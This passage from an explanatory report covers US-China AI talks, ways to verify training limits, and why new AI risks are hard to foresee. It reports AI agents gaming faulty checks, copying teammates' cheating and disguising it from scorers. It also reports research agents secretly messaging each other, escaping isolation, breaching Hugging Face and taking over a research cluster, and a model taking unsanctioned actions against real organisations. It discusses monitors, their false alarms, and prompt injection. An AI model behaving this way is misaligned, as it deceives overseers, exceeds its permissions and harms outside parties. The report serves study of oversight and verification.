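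Both texts leave out the same important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify, or what should happen after an alert. On Abbott and colleagues' three measures, the channel is low in obligation and precision and involves no delegation.

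A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set out a much more exact duty to warn. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Officials on both sides knew roughly which events counted. If an American AI model escaped its test environment and entered a Chinese power company's network, the company's engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack by the US military. A prompt call could prevent retaliation, but under the September texts an American official could decide that the intrusion was too minor to report, or wait for the developer to finish its own investigation.

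A hotline also works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The September outcomes included faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). This might help if the two governments connect it to the AI channel.

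On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list either subject. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, though Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on the 19th.

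Their accounts of that meeting differ as well. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Chinese report mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement, so the claim of a military agreement so far rests on Bessent's account of the conversation.

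### What each government wants

In September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments have since softened, but at Shenzhen Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

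Xi speaks more warmly of cooperation. Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that in June the Communist Party's main newspaper called AI a "new frontier" for working with the United States. However, China has not offered to limit its own training runs or admit inspectors, and because it is behind, it loses little by praising restraint in general terms.

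China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders whose main sessions the United States skipped. Tanner and colleagues report that its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai. The 29 countries that have signed its founding agreement could use it to share models, training and perhaps safety standards, but not to check American developers, because the United States is not a member.

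The United States has its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Neither group was set up to limit frontier AI, and a country that joins one for access to technology may be reluctant to criticise the group's sponsor.

Export controls are the biggest obstacle to an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best American chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent has seen few orders even for that chip, as Chinese firms try to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind.

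### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game theory model shows why both countries might race even though each would prefer a joint limit. Each side either keeps to the limit or races. The table gives one side's payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

| | The other keeps | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 2 |

If neither side can detect whether the other is racing, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A side that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

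Now suppose that each side has a probability q of catching the other's cheating in time, and that once this happens both go back to racing, for a payoff of 2. Let p be the probability that the other side keeps to the limit. A side that keeps gets 4 if the other does too. If the other cheats, it gets 2 when it catches the cheating and 0 when it does not:

Keeping = 4p + 2q(1 − p)

A side that races against one that keeps gets 2 if it is caught and 5 if it is not. If both race, it gets 2:

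Racing = p[2q + 5(1 − q)] + 2(1 − p)

Keeping is better when the first expression is larger. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + q) > 2 − 2q, or:

p > (2 − 2q) / (1 + q)

| Chance of catching a cheat in time (q) | Confidence needed that the other will keep (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 2, so never |
| 1/3 | More than 1, so never |
| 0.5 | More than 0.67 |
| 0.8 | More than 0.22 |

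Verification can therefore replace a good deal of trust. At q = 0.5, a government needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will comply before keeping the agreement is the better choice. At q = 0.8, keeping it is still better even if the government thinks cheating is much more likely than not. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, made a similar point to the Senate in 1988, when he said verification was effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

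The payoffs are invented, and changing them changes the answer. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 5, because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, keeping the agreement would be the better choice only if q exceeded 0.75. Even at q = 0.8, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would keep it. If both governments instead believed that a shared race would be as bad as being left behind, the payoff for a shared race would fall from 2 to 0. Any q above 0.2 would then make keeping the agreement the better choice, provided there was some chance that the other side would keep it too. A government's view of loss of control could therefore matter as much as the quality of the inspectors.

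The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It treats each country as a single player with the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead, companies have their own interests, and a third country might race. It also covers only one round, whereas in a long relationship a government might keep to a limit to preserve later cooperation, or cheat slightly to find out what the other notices.

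### How one side could check the other

A promise that "AI will remain under human control" is too vague for an inspector to check unless it is turned into specific claims, such as "No training run at this site used more than 10²⁶ operations between January and June". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by 12 Chinese, American and other authors, examines how to do this. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to a developer, proof-based verification on mathematical evidence about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips and data centres. The paper presents the three as complementary and stresses that some methods are much more mature than others.

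In practice, a negotiator would choose from six main sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government admits to having, in a form that others can test for contradictions | Whatever the government left out |
| Chip and data centre accounting | Roughly how much computing power a country has, and where | What the chips are computing, or how many the country has smuggled in or made secretly |
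| On-site inspection | Whether a declared site matches its declaration | Work at undeclared sites, or work that staff stopped before the visit |
| Embedded evaluators | How a developer trains, tests and uses its models from day to day | A separate secret project with different staff |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Intentions, concealment and undeclared projects | Much on their own, since witnesses can be mistaken, coached or afraid |
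| National intelligence | Large construction sites, power supplies, purchases and sometimes private messages | Usually, which software is running |

Declarations are useful, even if they sound weak, because every other method can be used to check them. If China declared 40 large data centres and an American satellite photographed a 41st, the United States could ask China about that site.

Chip accounting would start at the few factories that make advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number there and later check a random sample at the chips' declared locations. If 1% of a country's registered chips had gone missing, a random check of only 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But these checks would not reveal chips that were never registered. Export controls make verification harder because they push Chinese companies away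 from licensed Nvidia purchases, which leave a record in the United States, and towards smugglers and domestic factories, which leave no such record.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to know what they are used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. An inspector could later rerun a few short stretches of the training and check whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had secretly trained another model on those chips, it would be unable to account for the fingerprints from that training.

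The method works best for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to monitor because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look to an outside monitor much like serving customers. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan worried that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards this later stage of training.

The United States and China can each monitor the other with satellites and other national intelligence without asking permission. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 150 megawatts, and its cooling equipment and electrical substation are hard to hide. A smaller site inside an ordinary industrial park is easier to hide. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to publish their best evidence for fear of exposing a source, so a government can be certain of a violation but unable to convince its allies.

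People sometimes reveal what satellites miss. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly identified the uranium enrichment site at Natanz, which Iran had not declared. A secret AI project would need engineers, and some of them might talk. But a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to Americans would risk a charge of espionage, and so might an American who reported one to China. A treaty could protect witnesses who spoke to an international inspectorate instead, though each government would have to honour that protection even when the disclosures embarrassed it.

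In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and four colleagues surveyed the technical options and found that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. If each layer had only a 30% chance of catching a violation in time, and they were fully independent, at least one of the six would succeed about 88% of the time. That would be a high q in the racing game. But Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested, so neither government could rely on that figure today.

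### Inspections and secrets

Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal things it needs to hide, including where and how a rival could attack it. With lighter monitoring, the country could cheat. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff is the main reason arms control is so rare.

The risk that inspectors will learn secrets is especially serious for AI. An inspector might copy a frontier model's weights, or read a developer's training code for an afternoon and remember an idea worth months of progress. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory could discover how far the laboratory was behind its American competitors, which China would prefer to keep uncertain. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic could learn even more.

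Arms control negotiators found partial ways to let inspectors check compliance without exposing secrets. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. The Soviet Union was still allowed to make a missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile canister as it left the factory, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart but not to study the whole design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer displays before inspectors come in.

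For AI, a sealed device could examine a training record and report only whether the training run stayed within an agreed limit. Zero-knowledge proofs could also help, since they let one party prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data behind it. As of 2025, these proofs required far too much extra computing to cover a frontier training run, though they could cover smaller claims.

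Each side would also have to trust the device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in chips it was selling to China, after American legislators had proposed location tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. China is unlikely to accept verification hardware that American companies design alone, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese design. Joint development is a sensible solution, and Shih and colleagues pay particular attention to research that both countries could trust. Engineers can begin this work before there is a treaty, but they would have to decide how much sensitive information about chip security to share.

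The missile precedent only partly applies to AI. Missiles are large and have one purpose, so they are easier to count than what an AI agreement would cover. The Americans and Soviets also negotiated for decades, and China and the United States have less experience to build on. They have never agreed to limit each other's nuclear forces, and in July 2024 China suspended their arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

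### Which approach could lead to a deal?

Chinese and American specialists often recommend narrow cooperation on shared dangers. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without official talks. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, where Xiao is deputy director, suggests starting with cyber incidents that either side could mistake for deliberate escalation, and with biological misuse by small groups. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these.

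Sharing warnings needs little verification. If China warns the United States that criminals are using a certain model to design a pathogen, both countries are safer, and neither has had to slow its AI development. Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists have already identified some subjects for such warnings. However, reporting an accident reveals that a country has a capable model and has lost control of it, so officials will be tempted to stay silent about the incidents that matter most. A hotline also would not slow a race between the two countries, even if it worked well.

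*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is more ambitious. It argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Chip controls are the most obvious throttle. In the racing game with q = 0.5, if such a threat cut China's payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, the confidence China needed in American compliance would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

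A threat of this sort works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by agreeing. The United States tightened its controls just before the Shenzhen meeting without publicly offering to relax them in return for limits on training. This encouraged China to build its own chips and gave it no reason to sign anything. The controls also become less useful in bargaining as China makes more good chips. China can apply trade pressure too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and much electronic equipment, and won concessions from Washington within weeks. Such pressure could help to close a deal whose terms both sides already understood, but using it to start negotiations is risky.

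Others would secure the American lead first. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using, and Amodei's third step combines talks with China and strict export controls. A large lead also strengthens a country's negotiating position. But it gives the leader more to gain from racing on alone and the follower less reason to accept a limit that would freeze the gap. Waiting also uses up time that engineers need to build and test monitoring equipment, which would have to be working by 2028 if the two governments wanted a limit then.

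Some people doubt that any deal would hold, and both countries have given them reason to. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The United States left the treaty on missile defence in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the missile treaty that had put inspectors at Votkinsk in 2019. It left the last of these after accusing Russia of cheating.

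This record is a good argument against a pact that rests on trust, such as the 2015 one, which had no inspectors. It is a weaker argument against an agreement with enough monitoring to expose cheating in time. The missile treaty lasted three decades, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in its first three years. An AI limit could also be short-term and renewable, so a government that caught the other cheating would have lost months instead of years.

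Even so, the sceptics are right that simpler agreements have to come first. The United States and China have not yet defined which incidents their hotline covers, and an inspection regime would require agreement on much harder definitions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on a list of reportable incidents and naming two duty officers would be a small result, but each side could soon tell whether the other was answering the hotline.

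## Why are new AI risks so hard to foresee?

New AI risks are hard to foresee because models gain abilities sooner than specialists expect, testers see only a small part of what models will do in use, and agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. Forecasters have also predicted harms that did not occur. A list of reportable incidents, such as the one the United States and China still have to write, can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

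### Three kinds of unknown

Some dangers are already known, and only their size is uncertain. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, for example, but nobody can say whether they will do a little or a lot more damage next year. Investigators can at least count attacks and improve their estimates.

Other dangers are still hypothetical. One is a lasting rogue deployment, in which AI agents keep running inside a company without permission, hide from its staff and resist removal. METR studied this danger with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No company has publicly reported a lasting case, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on arguments about what agents could do and would tend to do.

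The only examples of unforeseen risks are past ones, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI assistant follows them. This would have been very hard to predict in 2015 because it came from a way of using AI that did not exist yet. Researchers described it in 2022, once companies were building products on models that follow written instructions.

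Whether a risk is unknown also depends on the person. A danger that alignment researchers have discussed for years can be new to the security engineer on duty when it happens.

### Abilities that arrive early

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and, in 3 of 10, solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

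AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

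The people who designed the range test frontier models for a living, yet they misjudged how long it would remain a difficult test. The result does not show that the models could break into a well-staffed bank, because their safeguards were switched off, they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

New AI risks are hard to foresee partly because a modest improvement at each step of an attack can produce a sudden improvement overall. An attack with many steps fails if any one of them fails. If a model succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in only about 3% of attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 99% per step, it completes the attack in about 72% of attempts. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would miss the gradual improvement in individual steps that led to this jump.

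Tracking the trend more finely helps, but the trend can change. AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, the length would grow 8 times at the slower rate and about 34 times at the faster one.

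Developers may produce a dangerous ability without aiming for it. AISI sees hacking skill increasingly as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). A company that trains a model to repair software may therefore make it better at hacking without ever deciding to. Anthropic and OpenAI were likewise testing new models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December.

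Specialists in biology made a larger error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Most predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team by April 2025, only months after the survey.

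This mistake affected the experts' view of the danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached that level. Many had therefore treated a fivefold increase in their own risk estimate as a distant possibility. However, the test used written questions, so it did not measure practical work with viruses.

### What tests miss

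Testers need a model's best effort to measure what it can do, and its normal behaviour to measure what it tends to do. A model that recognises a test, or cheats on it, may show them neither. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. The reviewers had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not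 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light, and the reviewers saw Anthropic's internal report but little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The company concedes much of the argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, notice tests more often than it thinks, or change suddenly as they grow.

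In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, which it cannot do if they learn only months later that a model may have crossed it.

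Researchers may not yet know how to foresee new AI risks more reliably. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass that test.

### Agents in groups

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much difference this makes to reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could report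 the fault, or break its instructions and write code designed only to pass the faulty check.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. A developer who tested these agents only one at a time would have expected about 7% to cheat.

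An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not stop the cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 still cheated. The record contained working code, so it may have shown agents how to cheat as well as serving as a sign of approval.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share stayed at 12%.

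The experiments don't show that every group of agents will go wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty check, so the results are weak evidence of how often such an outbreak would start by itself in ordinary work.

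### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks and it never does anything dangerous. Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

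(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, a limit of 3 in 1,000 means it could fail up to 30,000 times a day. The true number could be zero, but the company cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, it would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

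Even this limit holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the model will meet later. If a model fails only when it has internet access and an impossible task, a million clean tests without that combination won't reveal the failure. Attackers make the sample even less fair, because they search for the rare request that works and then repeat it. Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses, so 10,000 copies can fail together, while the formula treats each task as independent.

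Anthropic's searches show how much the conditions matter. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three of the four intrusions it has reported. The fourth was in a relevant set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That is a rate of about one case in 120 million transcripts.

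But all four happened in tests from a single supplier, where a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two figures cover different models and somewhat different behaviour, but they differ so much mainly because very few of the 481 million transcripts came from conditions in which such an incident could happen.

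### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, Amodei's second reason for pacing, is the best-documented case of a frontier developer being surprised by its own models. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. Agents it meant to keep apart and offline found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first message dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

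On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Security staff rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next five days they broke into Hugging Face, and by 19 July they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July OpenAI linked them to the intrusion Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier, and on 21 July it publicly acknowledged its part.

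METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in their hacking test. They then spent days trying to disguise the cheating, because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the agents gained nothing.

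**Earlier writing had predicted most of the individual behaviors.** In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, as some of the agents did when they collected passwords and access that their tasks did not require. In 2016 researchers including Amodei described reward hacking as a safety problem, and OpenAI published its example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed collusion among the main risks of multi-agent systems in 2025. METR's work on rogue deployments was then only months old.

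**The way these ingredients combined surprised OpenAI.** The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The company discovered only afterwards that agents without any communication tool had occasionally collaborated during training. It believes they picked up the habit in other training, where the company let them work together. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One noted that it should not harm a real company's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

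Better foresight would have helped, but so would acting on signs that people had already seen. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate once it knew what to look for, and the estimate has no independent support because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards.

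OpenAI has since required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also isolated its test environments more strictly, and is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

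Most of these changes address the route that the agents took in July, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents "may not resemble this one". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own, smaller incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in its models. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in earlier safety documents, but it had not known where they would cause harm.

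### Harms that did not arrive

Some well-known warnings have proved wrong or premature. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI fakes to overwhelm voters. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified on elections, politics and social topics. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss things, but fakes on the scale people expected would have been hard to overlook.

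Forecasters overestimated how many novices with access to AI would succeed in a 2025 biology trial. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models, including some without biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for the group without AI, a difference of about one person.

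The forecasters had therefore overestimated how much AI would help in practice, in the same field where others had badly underestimated its test scores. Two older exercises also fit this pattern. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on standard AI tests, and in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included a question on mathematics.

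| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on written problems | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

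In the first three cases a model only had to answer questions, but in the last a person had to use the answers to do something difficult, which took more than knowing what to do. A high test score is better evidence of what a model knows than of how much harm will follow. However, four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier.

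After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems reasonable, since one trial with older models could not show that later models would be equally unhelpful. Some harms also fail to appear because people took precautions, and these are hard to distinguish from harms that were never likely.

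False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. Needlessly delaying an AI model could postpone useful medical research, and officials who have acted on a mistaken warning may ignore later ones.

The same problem arises in daily monitoring. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10 million daily tasks are dangerous, and that its monitor catches nearly all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alerts for every real one, and would soon learn to assume that alerts were false. In Anthropic's large search, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, or 2.3 million for each serious incident. Anthropic could review that many only by using Claude, so the result depended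 partly on an AI system's judgement of AI systems.

### How forecasters changed their dates in 2026

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people have moved in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group that modelled Anthropic's training delay, published a model that put the full automation of coding a few years later than its earlier work had. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates much earlier. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the author with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

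Nextgov/FCW reported in November that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is weak evidence for such a large change, because outsiders cannot easily check the estimate and the speedup could level off. But the cyber ranges fell over the same months, and forecasters who wait for better evidence may get it only after the ability exists.

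## What methods search for risks that have not yet appeared?

Most of the methods developers and governments use to find new risks begin with a danger that somebody has already named. The analyst then works out how it could happen, how likely it is or how to detect it. Open-ended testing and incident reports are better at revealing risks that nobody anticipated, but only after a model has behaved unexpectedly.

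### Structured risk identification in Europe

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a detailed official procedure. A company gathers information about its model and similar ones, including past incidents, and adds outside evidence such as research, forecasts and interviews. It then takes four steps:

1. **List the possible risks.** The company looks for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
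2. **Examine each one.** It considers how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and what might cause it. The code suggests 37 possible causes: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's design or surroundings.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.** A risk qualifies if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The four risks that every signatory must examine, such as loss of control, always qualify.
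4. **Write scenarios.** For each systemic risk, the company describes how it could lead to harm. Later tests and estimates build on these scenarios.

The list of causes is quite good. In July 2025 it already included "colluding" with other AI models, access to tools, and weak infrastructure security, all of which contributed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a year later. But 37 causes can form 7,770 different groups of three, and no company will write a scenario for each. The procedure can therefore miss an accident even when all of its causes are on the list.

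Some dangers also fall outside the procedure because they do not need a frontier model. According to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local devices could power a self-spreading program, or worm, that changes its strategy as it moves. Models small enough to run on local devices will usually be below the European threshold, so their developers do not have to follow the procedure.

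*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that, at least until late 2025, most companies' published frameworks hardly dealt with unknown risks.

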